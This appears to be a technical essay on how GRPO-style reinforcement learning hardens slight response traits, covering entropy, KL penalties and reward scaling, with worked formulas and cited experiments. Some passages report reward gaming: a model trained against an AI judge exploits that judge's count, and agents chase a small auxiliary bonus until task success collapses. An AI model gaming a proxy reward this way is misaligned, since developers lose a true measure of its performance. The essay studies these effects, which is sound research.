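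Token entropy is still somewhat informative. GTPO kept the smallest share of strategies of any method with reported results. It also solved fewer problems than the starting models with 64 attempts per problem (85.6% against 92.8%, and 89.6% against 94.8%). Each method had only one training run per model size, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

Token entropy can fall even if the model becomes no more certain within any kind of response. In all 12 comparisons in the study, wrong responses had higher token entropy than correct ones. The difference also appeared when both came from the same problems, and it was statistically clear in 10 of the 12 cases. If correct responses average 0.2 nats per token and wrong ones 0.4, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 80% lowers token entropy from 0.30 to 0.24 nats merely because there are fewer wrong responses, and this drop is almost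 90 times the direct effect of a hardening trait.

The covariance formula can predict whether average entropy will rise or fall, but it doesn't identify which strategies or traits have lost variety. When the study applied the formula to the full vocabulary, it correctly predicted the direction of change between checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases. This supports the theorem more strongly than the batch-wide estimates did.

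### A few positions that change a lot

Most tokens contribute little to the average. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a median of only 0.02 nats per token when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes its own chat responses. The changes RLVR makes are also concentrated in a small share of positions.

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR, one with DAPO and one with SimpleRL, which restricts updates more tightly. At each position in the trained models' responses to AIME 2024 problems, the researchers measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token distributions before and after training. This measure is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.693. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

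The few positions that changed account for most of the gain in accuracy. Meng and colleagues generated solutions with the starting model but used the trained model's next token wherever the two diverged strongly. With SimpleRL, replacing about 38 tokens per response, or 3.9%, raised accuracy from 8.2% to over 25%, the trained model's level. In the reverse experiment, putting 29 of the starting model's tokens into the trained model's responses lowered accuracy from 25.5% to below 8.3%. With DAPO, whose accuracy was much higher, it took 280 replacements in the first experiment and 173 in the second.

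Divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose slightly towards the end. A model would usually restate the question, if it does so at all, at the start and format the answer at the end. Such traits could therefore change sharply while the average over the whole response barely changes.

At the positions that changed most, training mainly reordered tokens that were already likely. The trained model's most likely token was among the starting model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases it was already the starting model's top token, so training had often strengthened an existing preference. If one of two possible tokens rises from 55% to 99% probability, the divergence is 0.17, well above the 0.1 cutoff that Meng and colleagues used for a large change. They didn't separate tokens that affect correctness from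 tokens that affect only style, so we can't tell from their results how many of the strengthened preferences were for traits the verifier doesn't check.

### Counting the trait directly

Neither a healthy entropy curve nor a collapsing one shows whether a particular trait has become fixed. To find out, a developer has to sample responses and count how many have the trait. Soubki and colleagues point out that whether a response shows an output-level trait depends only on the prompt and the response, however the model changes internally. The same test therefore works at every stage of training.

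*DyJR* (2026) reports such a count. The researchers first fine-tuned a model to answer database questions in five styles of reasoning, each with its own opening phrase. They drew 32 responses to each test question and counted the styles. Before reinforcement learning, all five appeared for about 80% of questions. After GRPO, for 95% of questions, only one appeared. Token entropy couldn't have identified this change, because it doesn't distinguish a choice of style from a choice of wording. The count doesn't explain why one style became dominant, though, and that style may have earned more reward.

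Measuring entropy only where the model makes the choice only partly solves the problem. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) tracks the entropy of the first token, which depends only on the prompt, and finds that it falls steadily during training. But if a model has ten equally likely opening words and restates the question after every one of them, the entropy of the first token is 2.3 nats even though the entropy of whether the model restates the question is zero.

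*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) identifies the related problem that entropy measures the spread of a distribution, not how close the decision is. If one token has a probability of 90% and 1,000 others share the remaining 10% equally, the entropy is 1.02 nats. An even choice between two tokens has a lower entropy, 0.693 nats, even though one token is clearly favoured in the first case and neither is in the second.

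Other summary measures also mix traits with wording. *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes an entropy that counts only correct responses, so that varied mistakes don't look like useful diversity. This entropy still includes every difference in phrasing, so the paper counts solution strategies separately.

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding varied text can make a model's wording more varied while reducing the number of distinct approaches it uses. Qwen2.5-3B used an average of 2.30 distinct approaches across 16 correct solutions before training, 1.79 after GRPO and 1.52 after a method that also rewarded textual variety. In the part of training when textual variety grew, 80.6% of the growth came from solutions that shared an approach.

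A direct count can also become unreliable if it is used as a training target. When Lee and colleagues rewarded the number of approaches that an AI judge recognised, that judge's count fell by 18% during training while an independent judge's count fell by 38%. The test for a trait is therefore best kept out of the reward.

The trait should also be counted within each prompt, because a rate of 50% over a whole test set could mean that the model varies its behaviour on every prompt, or that it always shows the trait on half the prompts and never on the rest. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by calculating the probability that two correct responses to the same prompt use different solutions. This probability fell after RLVR in 14 of 15 comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B. For a yes-or-no trait, the corresponding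 probability is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the trait rate on that prompt. It is 0.495 at a rate of 55% and 0.020 at 99%.

If responses are independent, 100 of them are enough to tell a trait rate of 55% from one of 99%, since the standard errors are about 5 points and 1 point. Detecting the original slight preference, 55% rather than 50%, takes many more. With 1,600 responses, the standard error near 50% is 1.25 points, so 55% is four standard errors from an even split. Rates of 99% and 99.9% are also hard to tell apart with 100 responses, which would contain on average one exception at 99% and 0.1 at 99.9%. Yet their log-odds differ by 2.3, more than half the difference in log-odds between 55% and 99%.

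## A trait that earns slightly more reward

A trait can earn extra reward in two ways. Developers sometimes add a small bonus to the verifier's reward, for example to encourage short responses. Or the trait may help the model reach the right answer, so that responses with the trait pass the verifier more often. Both create a positive reward gap and raise the trait rate, but they differ in how far they can raise it. GRPO's scaling of rewards can also make a tiny bonus affect the trait rate as strongly as a large one.

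### How fast the preference grows

Suppose responses that restate the question earn 0.1 more reward on average than responses that don't. Let $p$ be the fraction of responses with this trait and $d$ be the reward gap. If we leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation for now, responses with the trait have an average advantage of $(1-p)d$, and responses without it have an average advantage of $-pd$.

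Under the natural gradient, each option's logit changes by the learning rate $\eta$ times its advantage, so one step changes the log-odds by

$$\eta(1-p)d + \eta\,p\,d = \eta\,d$$

The trait rate cancels out, so the log-odds rise at a constant rate. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports more generally that, under idealised learning dynamics, the logarithm of the ratio between any two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly.

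The plain gradient also multiplies each logit's change by the option's probability, so one step changes the log-odds by

$$\eta\,p(1-p)d + \eta\,(1-p)p\,d = 2\eta\,p(1-p)\,d$$

This rate is highest at a trait rate of 50% and falls towards zero near certainty. Adding up the steps gives the amount of training needed to move the log-odds from $L_0$ to $L_1$, measured as the learning rate times the number of steps:

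$$\text{natural: } \frac{L_1-L_0}{d} \qquad\quad \text{plain: } \frac{1}{2d}\Big[\,2L+e^{L}-e^{-L}\,\Big]_{L_0}^{L_1}$$

For a gap of 0.1, the two gradients need these amounts:

| Change in trait rate | Natural gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 90% | 20 | 62 |
| 90% to 99% | 24 | 474 |
| **55% to 99%** | **44** | **537** |
| 99% to 99.9% | 23 | 4,523 |

The plain gradient is slow near certainty because the model rarely produces the alternative. Training can only detect that one option earns more by comparing it with the other. When 55% of responses show the trait, about 1% of groups of eight contain only one of the two options. At 99%, all eight responses show the trait in 92% of groups, and those groups can't change the trait's log-odds.

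These amounts don't convert directly into training steps, because a real learning rate acts on parameters that many choices share. They do show that, under either gradient, a gap of 0.01 takes ten times as long as a gap of 0.1, and that the trait ends up equally common with either gap.

A reward gap can also harden a trait that the model rarely shows at first. If the trait begins at 5%, the plain gradient takes 665 units to bring it to 99%, only 24% more than from 55%. With a positive gap, the starting rate affects how long hardening takes but not its direction.

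Chance can hide a small gap for a while. If the model solves a problem half the time, and four responses in a group restate the question while four don't, the difference between their success rates has a standard deviation of about 0.35. You can therefore learn almost nothing about a gap of 0.1 from a single group. But the effect of the gap grows in proportion to the number of groups, while the effect of chance grows with the square root of that number. The two are equal after about 13 groups for a gap of 0.1, and after about 1,250 for a gap of 0.01.

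### Where a KL penalty stops the rise

Without a KL penalty, the log-odds rise for as long as the gap lasts. The penalty opposes the rise more strongly the further the policy has moved. If the reference model's trait rate is $p_0$ and the trait earns a bonus $d$, the part of the objective that concerns the trait is

$$J(p) = p\,d - \beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

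The first term is the average bonus and the second is the penalty. Differentiating with respect to $p$ and setting the result to zero gives

$$d = \beta\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right]$$

The best policy therefore has log-odds that exceed the reference model's by $d/\beta$. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{\,d/\beta}$$

The same calculation for whole responses shows that the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward. Dymetman proves that this policy is the only optimum, and that maximising the penalised objective is equivalent to minimising a KL divergence from it.

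A bonus of 0.01, one hundredth of the reward for a correct answer, leads to very different trait rates depending on $\beta$:

| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Trait that starts at 55% | Trait that starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 57% | 5.5% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 77% | 12.5% |
| 0.001 | 22,026 | 99.996% | 99.9% |

Reducing $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.001 turns a moderate preference into near-certainty. The trait's initial frequency then has almost no influence, so even a trait that appeared in one response in twenty ends up in almost all of them.

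This exponential is central to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026). GX-Chen and colleagues point out that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and that a coefficient as low as 0.001 leaves effectively one solution. The loss of variety can therefore come from the objective itself, though researchers often treat it as a fault of the training algorithm, such as too little exploration. If the objective has a concentrated optimum, a better optimiser will only reach that optimum more reliably. GX-Chen and colleagues find the same problem with entropy bonuses, and propose a method called MARA, which changes the rewards so that the optimum itself is varied.

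*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) starts from the same formula but reaches the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. It correctly proves that every option the reference model might choose keeps some probability at the optimum, but this rules out only complete collapse. In the last row of the table, a trait that started at 55% would be missing from about one response in 27,000, which is still collapse for anyone who wants to know whether the model varies its behaviour.

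The penalty also takes time to have an effect. Under the natural gradient, with time $t$ measured as the learning rate times the number of steps, the log-odds follow

$$L(t) = L_0 + \frac{d}{\beta}\left(1-e^{-\beta t}\right)$$

With a bonus of 0.01 and a $\beta$ of 0.001, a trait rises from 55% to 99% in about 579 units, compared with 439 without a penalty. A penalty this weak makes the rise take about a third longer but doesn't prevent it.

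In principle, a stronger penalty could allow large gains in accuracy while limiting the effect of small bonuses, because the odds depend on the exponential of the reward difference. Suppose the reference model solves a problem half the time. By Dymetman's formula for right-or-wrong rewards, the best policy with a $\beta$ of 0.22 solves it 99% of the time. At that setting, a bonus of 0.01 would raise a trait only from 55% to 56%. Developers who use a much smaller coefficient, or none, lose this protection. Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the penalty because it seems too conservative for long reasoning.

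### When the gap comes from accuracy

The exponential applies in full when the trainer pays a bonus for the trait. If the reward is purely right or wrong and the trait only helps with accuracy, the optimum is much milder. Suppose the reference model is correct in 51% of responses that restate the question and in 50% of the others. The average gap is again 0.01. Let $a_1$ and $a_0$ stand for the two accuracies. Applying the formula to each response and adding up the probabilities multiplies the odds of the trait by

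$$\frac{1-a_1+a_1e^{1/\beta}}{1-a_0+a_0e^{1/\beta}}$$

As $\beta$ shrinks, this factor approaches $a_1/a_0$, which is 1.02 here. The trait rate therefore rises from 55% to no more than 55.5%, whereas a bonus of the same average size would raise it above 99.99%.

The difference arises because the best policy answers correctly with or without the trait. Once the model does this, restating the question no longer makes a correct answer more likely, so the reward gap closes. But a bonus still gives one correct response more reward than another, however good the model becomes.

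This is a special case of Dymetman's main result. For right-or-wrong rewards, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model as $\beta$ shrinks. This is the reference model with its wrong responses removed, so correct responses keep their original proportions. The objective therefore doesn't always require collapse. With a small penalty and a purely right-or-wrong reward, the ideal policy is roughly as varied as the reference model's correct responses.

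Dymetman argues, however, that real training may never reach this policy. Because a language model chooses one token at a time, it may be unable to represent the filtered distribution exactly. It can much more easily give high probability to one correct response. When $\beta$ is small, a slight advantage in accuracy outweighs any loss of variety, so the best policy the model can represent may be one that repeats a few safe answers.

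He demonstrates the problem using sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which makes 9 of the 27 sequences correct. The trained model's only input is the previous token, so it has no access to the first token when it generates the last. At a $\beta$ of 0.2, it assigns 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat a single token. At 0.1, it assigns 97% to one of them. The filtered model assigns about 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences whose middle token differs from the other two, which the trained model rarely produces.

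The restriction to the previous token doesn't fully explain the collapse. At small values of $\beta$, the trained model has a total variation distance of 0.67 from the filtered distribution, while another model of the same kind achieves 0.37. Dymetman also found that a model able to represent the filtered distribution exactly still collapses at small values of $\beta$, because correctness rises steeply early in training. These are toy models, and he presents the extension to large language models as a qualitative prediction. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a trait will stop at 55.5% in practice. While the model is still learning, a small accuracy gap drives the trait up just as a bonus would, and the trait may not fall back once the gap closes.

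### How a tiny bonus becomes a large advantage

So far, a bonus of 0.01 has acted as a gap of 0.01. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes this completely when every response is correct. Suppose the trainer pays a bonus $b$ for the trait, and let $t_i$ be 1 if response $i$ shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. In a group where every response is correct, the rewards are $1 + b\,t_i$. Their standard deviation is $b\,\sigma_t$, where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the $t_i$. The advantage is therefore

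$$A_i = \frac{b\,(t_i-\bar t\,)}{b\,\sigma_t} = \frac{t_i-\bar t}{\sigma_t}$$

The size of the bonus cancels out. If four responses in a group of eight correct ones restate the question, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, whether the bonus is 0.01 or 1. The same happens in a group of eight wrong responses if the trainer gives the bonus to wrong answers too.

With groups of two, the division keeps only the sign of the reward difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. A correct response that restates the question then beats one that doesn't by exactly as much as a correct response beats a wrong one.

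Training software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which limits how small a bonus can be and still have this effect. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) includes the constant in its derivation and sets it to one millionth. If half the responses have the trait, even a bonus of one millionth would then produce about a third of the full advantage.

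Their own bonus shows why the problem is easy to miss. They gave responses +1 for agreeing with the majority answer and −1 otherwise, then adjusted the rewards of agreeing responses by at most 0.05. An agreeing response therefore always earned at least 0.95, so the bonus could never make a disagreeing response score higher than an agreeing one. But this limit applies to the rewards, and when every response in a group agrees, the small differences become full-sized advantages. The whole group can also be wrong, because the reward measures agreement instead of correctness.

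In a mixed group, the difference between right and wrong answers dominates the standard deviation, so the bonus stays small. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, and half of the correct and half of the wrong ones restate the question. With a bonus of 0.01, the advantages are:

| | Restates the question | Goes straight to the working |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.01 | +0.99 |
| Wrong | −0.99 | −1.01 |

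The advantages of the responses that restate the question sum to 0.04, compared with 4 in the unanimous group, so one unanimous group reinforces the trait as much as 100 of these mixed groups.

A single formula covers both cases. Let $\sigma_c$ be the standard deviation of the right-or-wrong rewards in the group, and suppose that the trait is unrelated to correctness. The push on the trait, meaning the summed advantage of the responses that show it divided by the group size, is

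$$\text{push} = \frac{b\,\sigma_t^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+b^2\sigma_t^2}}$$

When $\sigma_c$ is much larger than $b\,\sigma_t$, the push is about $b\,\sigma_t^2/\sigma_c$, which is proportional to the bonus. When $\sigma_c$ is zero, the push equals $\sigma_t$, regardless of the bonus's size. One wrong response prevents most of this amplification. With seven of eight correct, $\sigma_c$ is 0.33, so the push is only about 1.5 times its value in an evenly split group.

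### The effect grows as accuracy rises

The chance that all eight responses are correct is the model's accuracy on the problem raised to the eighth power. It is 0.4% at an accuracy of 50% and 66% at 95%. The next table shows the average push from a bonus of 0.01 when four of the eight responses show the trait, whether or not they are correct:

| Accuracy on the problem | Groups with eight correct responses | Average push with the division | Average push without it |
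|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.009 | 0.0025 |
| 80% | 17% | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| 95% | 66% | 0.33 | 0.0025 |
| 99% | 92% | 0.46 | 0.0025 |

As accuracy rises from 50% to 95%, the average push grows more than 35-fold, although the bonus stays the same. At 50% accuracy, fewer than 1% of groups are unanimous, but they account for over 40% of the push. A developer who tests a bonus early in training and finds that it has little influence may therefore be misled.

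Real datasets produce unanimous groups earlier than the first row suggests, because they mix easy and hard problems. Bay and Yearick examined about 216,000 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous, and drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. In their simulated training run, this share rose towards 100% as the policy mastered the problems. A bonus for the trait makes these otherwise inactive groups affect training again, but they can reinforce only the trait.

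The division also makes a KL penalty less effective. GRPO usually applies the penalty separately from the reward, as Gwak and Ritter do, so the division enlarges the bonus but not the penalty. In an all-correct group, the advantages of responses with and without the trait differ by $1/\sigma_t$, which is at least 2, compared with 0.01 without the division. At a $\beta$ of 0.01, the log-odds of the trait would have to rise by about 200 before the penalty balanced the enlarged bonus. Without the division, they would rise by 1 and stop at a trait rate of 77%.

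Training time shrinks in the same way. If every group is all-correct and the groups are large, the plain gradient moves the log-odds at a rate of $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The trait then goes from 55% to 99% in about 10 units of training, whatever the size of the bonus. Without the division, a bonus of 0.01 would take about 5,370 units. The push still weakens near certainty, but much more slowly than it does without the division. Groups of eight would take longer than large ones, because near certainty most of them contain only responses with the trait.

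### What happens in real training

The clearest test of the cancellation comes from groups in which every attempt fails. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models to complete household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Success earned a reward of 10. The model also had to predict features of what it would see next, and earned a small bonus whenever its predictions improved from one step to the next. Success was rare early on, so in many groups the attempts' rewards differed mainly because of the bonus.

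Wang tried bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and every run ended with a success rate of 1% or less, even though the models predicted almost perfectly. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2 respectively, with no trend. (Advantages could be this large because the software compared up to 200 individual steps at once instead of four whole attempts.) When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of runs without a bonus, which is strong evidence that the division caused the collapse.

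The bonus in this experiment rewarded a skill that interfered with the task, so the damage showed up in the success rate. A harmless trait, such as restating the question, would become more common under the same pressure without lowering accuracy, so a developer might not notice it.

Wang also explains that a bonus stays dangerous as long as the responses in a group differ in the rewarded property, because GRPO enlarges whatever differences remain. For a yes-or-no trait, the pressure ends when every response shows the trait, which by then is completely fixed. A property such as length can vary indefinitely, so the pressure can continue well past the point the developer intended.

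Experiments with rewards for brevity seem to show this, although the evidence is less clean. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems with groups of 16. All the runs below paid a bonus of up to 0.3 for short correct answers, and three of them also adjusted the reward of wrong answers according to length. The model started at 88.8% accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark, with an average of 5,553 tokens per response. After 1,200 steps, the results were:

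| Length coefficient for wrong answers | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first run) | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0 (second run) | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

The authors attribute the three collapses at non-zero coefficients to penalties on long wrong answers, which GRPO enlarges in all-wrong groups. A coefficient of 0.01 did as much damage as one of 0.10, which is consistent with the coefficient cancelling out in those groups. But the reward formula printed in the paper penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, so it would favour longer responses in all-wrong groups. One of the two runs without the penalty also collapsed, at about the same time as the run with a coefficient of 0.01.

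The bonus for short correct answers, which all five runs shared, may therefore be the better explanation. In all-correct groups, the division enlarges this bonus in the same way, and the paper gives this as the reason the second run collapsed. The paper's calculation for two responses gives an advantage of exactly 1, however small the difference in length. This contradicts its statement that the advantage grows without limit as the lengths in a group become nearly equal.

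Amplifying small reward differences doesn't always ruin training. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies a system that recommends items, where the reward is the share of people who named an item. If 40 people responded, an item that one person named can receive the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. With ordinary right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, dividing by each group's standard deviation changes the relative scale of mixed groups by a factor of at most 1.51. Training with the fractional reward diverged on one model after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally with a control on response length, and the division improved its results. The paper therefore treats the amplification as a worst case.

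A bonus may also help partly by reactivating unanimous groups, whatever trait it rewards. Gwak and Ritter tested this by giving agreeing responses random scores. On four benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 25.5% after training without a bonus, 26.0% with random scores and 27.6% with their main score, which was based on how the model's uncertainty varied over a response. The confidence interval for the difference between the random and main scores' results just includes zero. They suggest a stricter control that shuffles the actual bonuses among the agreeing responses, which would keep the advantages the same size but break their link to the trait.

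### Dropping the division or the groups

The most direct remedy is to leave out the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The bonus then keeps its original size in every group, as the last column of the accuracy table shows. Bay and Yearick point out that this also gives very easy and very hard problems relatively less weight than they have in GRPO. In their simulation, the hardest quarter of problems reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Dropping the division to restrain a trait may therefore make the model learn hard problems more slowly.

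The effect of the division depends on the kind of reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without it in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. Their reward model gave continuous scores, so small and possibly meaningless differences were common. Dropping the division raised the model's win rate on a chat benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%. When they also rewarded varied responses, dropping it raised the average number of distinct responses per prompt from 3.35 to 5.49. On maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, dropping it had little effect. This fits the algebra, because when every response in a group is correct and there is no bonus, the division has no reward differences to enlarge.

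Another remedy is to discard unanimous groups, as the training method DAPO does. The result depends on which reward the filter uses. A filter based on correctness removes every all-correct group, so the bonus acts only in mixed groups, where it stays small. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) uses this kind of filter, removing groups in which every response earns the maximum reward, measured before any adjustment for length. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, also prefer DAPO to GRPO for training with a length penalty.

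If the filter discards only groups in which every response has the same total reward, it will keep an all-correct group when some responses earn the bonus for the trait and others don't. At an accuracy of 95% and a trait rate of 55%, rewards would differ only because of the trait in about two-thirds of the groups that pass. The training log would show a learning signal in nearly every group, but most of those signals would come only from the bonus.

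A filter on total reward can still work if it is based on how much the rewards vary. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) ranks prompts by the variance of their total rewards and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total variance. With a bonus of 0.01, an all-correct group has a variance of at most 0.000025, compared with 0.25 for a half-correct group. Such a filter would discard the all-correct groups first if the batch contains enough mixed ones.

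In Wang's household tasks, filtering out the all-fail groups prevented the worst of the collapse but left a shortfall of 9.9 percentage points. Each group pooled the rewards of many steps, so the bonus may still have had a large influence in the groups that remained. Filtering on correctness should work better when each response receives a single right-or-wrong verdict, because one wrong answer in eight is enough to limit the influence of a small bonus.

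Neither remedy removes the reward gap. Without a KL penalty, even an unscaled bonus of 0.01 keeps raising the trait's log-odds for as long as training continues, though far more slowly.

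## A trait that earns no extra reward

Suppose the reward gap is zero. Responses that restate the question are correct as often as those that don't, and the trainer gives no bonus for restating it. The covariance theorem then predicts no change. But a 55% preference could still become fixed if common responses gain from being sampled more often, if chance differences between groups add up, or if clipping favours responses that are already likely.

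### How the commoner of two equal outcomes pulls ahead

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinha, Elango and Liu, argues that training ends with one outcome taking over even when several earn the same reward. The argument uses a simplified model in which each outcome $i$ has its own logit, a probability $p_i$ and an advantage $a_i$ (without GRPO's division by the standard deviation). Under the plain gradient, the logit rises at the rate $p_i a_i$. The ratio of two outcomes therefore changes as

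$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

If both outcomes have the same advantage $a$, the right-hand side is $a(p_i - p_j)$. When $a$ is positive, the more common outcome grows relative to the rarer one. This widens the difference $p_i - p_j$, which speeds up the growth. Sinha and colleagues conclude that any small lead amplifies itself and that nothing in the objective can restore the balance.

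The equation is correct for this model, but the feedback loop favours the more common kind of correct response only while correct responses have a positive advantage. This advantage shrinks as the model improves. Once every response is correct, all advantages are zero and the ratio stops changing.

The effect is reversed among wrong responses, because their advantage is negative and the most common mistake therefore loses probability fastest. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives both effects in a model that sorts responses into correct and wrong types. The correct type that starts out most common eventually takes over, while the wrong types move toward equal frequency. If 55% of the correct responses and 55% of the wrong ones restate the question, the two effects almost cancel at first. The share of all responses that restate it changes appreciably only as the mistakes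 disappear. The covariance calculation did not show this because it pooled correct and wrong responses.

The loop also depends on using the plain gradient. The natural gradient removes the factor $p_i$, so the log-ratio of two responses' probabilities changes at the rate $a_i - a_j$, which is zero when the responses are tied. The KL-penalised optimum also keeps tied responses in the reference model's proportions. The natural gradient is therefore a counterexample to Sinha and colleagues' claim that the collapse is independent of the optimisation algorithm. They also describe it as independent of entropy regularisation, but a penalty changes the objective from which the equation is derived.

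### How far the effect goes

Suppose that 33% of responses are correct and restate the question, 27% are correct and don't restate it, and 40% are wrong. Restating then appears in 33/60, or 55%, of the correct responses. Both kinds of correct response have an advantage of 0.4, so the log-odds of this share start to rise at a rate of 0.4 × (0.33 − 0.27) = 0.024. Under the plain gradient, a reward gap of about 0.05 would raise the log-odds of a 55% trait at the same rate.

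The push weakens as the error rate falls. If all wrong responses count as one outcome, solving the equations gives a direct relation between the trait's share $s$ and the model's accuracy $A$:

$$\frac{(2s-1)^3}{s^2(1-s)^2} = C\,\frac{A}{1-A}$$

The starting point determines the constant $C$, which is about 0.011 here. The trait's share is 68% when accuracy is 99%, and 81% when accuracy is 99.9%. The share reaches 99% only when the model makes about one mistake in 880,000 responses.

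These figures depend on how many separate outcomes the model can produce. The second column of the table below shows the example just described. The third column splits the mistakes equally among ten outcomes. The fourth keeps one wrong outcome but splits each kind of correct response into ten equally common wordings, each with its own logit.

| Accuracy | One wrong outcome | Ten wrong outcomes | Ten wordings of each correct kind |
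|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (start) | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 90% | 59% | 69% | 55% |
| 99% | 68% | 94% | 56% |
| 99.9% | 81% | 99% | 57% |

The preference hardens faster when the mistakes are varied, because training takes longer to remove them and the more common correct response has more time to increase its lead. Varied wording slows the hardening, because the effect depends on the probability of each individual wording, which is then only a tenth as large.

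The hardening also takes time. In the second column, the plain gradient takes about 69 units of training to reach 99% accuracy and another 550 to reach 99.9%. With large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation shortens these times to about 12 and 27 units. It doesn't change the shares in the table, because it multiplies every advantage by the same factor.

Equal rewards can therefore strengthen a slight preference, but in the basic example they do so slowly and leave it far from fixed. We can't tell from the calculation which column is closest to a real language model, whose responses share parameters and don't have separate logits.

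Sinha and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world where an agent could reach one rewarded outcome by 35 paths and an equally rewarded one by 7. GRPO found both early in training, but almost all of its samples ended at the outcome with 35 paths, even with an entropy bonus. This fits the theory, but chance could have produced the same result. If all 42 paths start out equally likely, the first outcome has five-sixths of the probability, and a random process that settles on one outcome would settle on that one in five runs out of six.

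### Chance differences between groups

A tie holds only on average. In a particular group, the correct responses may happen to include more that restate the question, and the update then favours the trait. For a trait unrelated to correctness, the push from a mixed group has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{G}}$$

Here $p$ is the trait rate and $G$ is the group size. At a trait rate of 55% and a group size of eight, the expression equals 0.18. Groups in which every answer earns the same reward give no push, so this source of change also disappears as the model stops making mistakes.

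Over many groups, these pushes partly cancel. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an update after every group, 1,000 mixed groups would typically move the log-odds by about 0.56, enough to take a trait from 55% up to 68% or down to 41%. Real training averages many groups in each update. If each update used 128 mixed groups, 1,000 updates would typically move the log-odds by only 0.05. Chance therefore has little effect on a trait that all prompts share, unless the learning rate is high or training is very long.

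Rad and colleagues compare this process to genetic drift, in which a gene variant spreads or dies out by luck. They describe the noise with the Wright–Fisher model from population genetics. In its basic form, one variant always takes over eventually, and each variant's chance of doing so equals its starting share. A trait that begins at 55% would then become universal in 55% of training runs and vanish in the rest. Repeating a run with different random seeds can help distinguish drift from a systematic push, because a push would lead to the same outcome in nearly every run.

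They also trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with a verifier whose verdicts were no better than chance. Over five runs, average accuracy rose by only 0.6 percentage points, to 13.4%, while with an accurate verifier it reached 20.8%. This fits the prediction that random rewards have no systematic direction. But an average over runs and problems could hide traits that drifted up in one run and down in another.

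### Random rewards and reasoning in code

Random rewards make every trait a tied trait, including those that help the model answer correctly. The best-known experiment of this kind had a surprising result. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with several rewards, one of which was a coin toss that ignored the response. They used GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, standard clipping and no KL penalty. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 49.4% by these amounts:

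| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common but incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The model's use of code changed along with its accuracy. Before training, it wrote Python in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. With random rewards, its rate gradually rose to 95.6%. When correct answers were rewarded, it rose sharply at first, then fell as the model became better at reasoning in words.

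Code reasoning helped this model. Before training, its accuracy was 60.9% in responses with code and 28.0% in the others. If those figures had stayed the same, the rise in the share of responses with code from 65% to 95.6% would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain from random rewards. A separate test supports a causal link. When the researchers made the untrained model begin each response with a sentence proposing to use Python, accuracy rose by 15 points.

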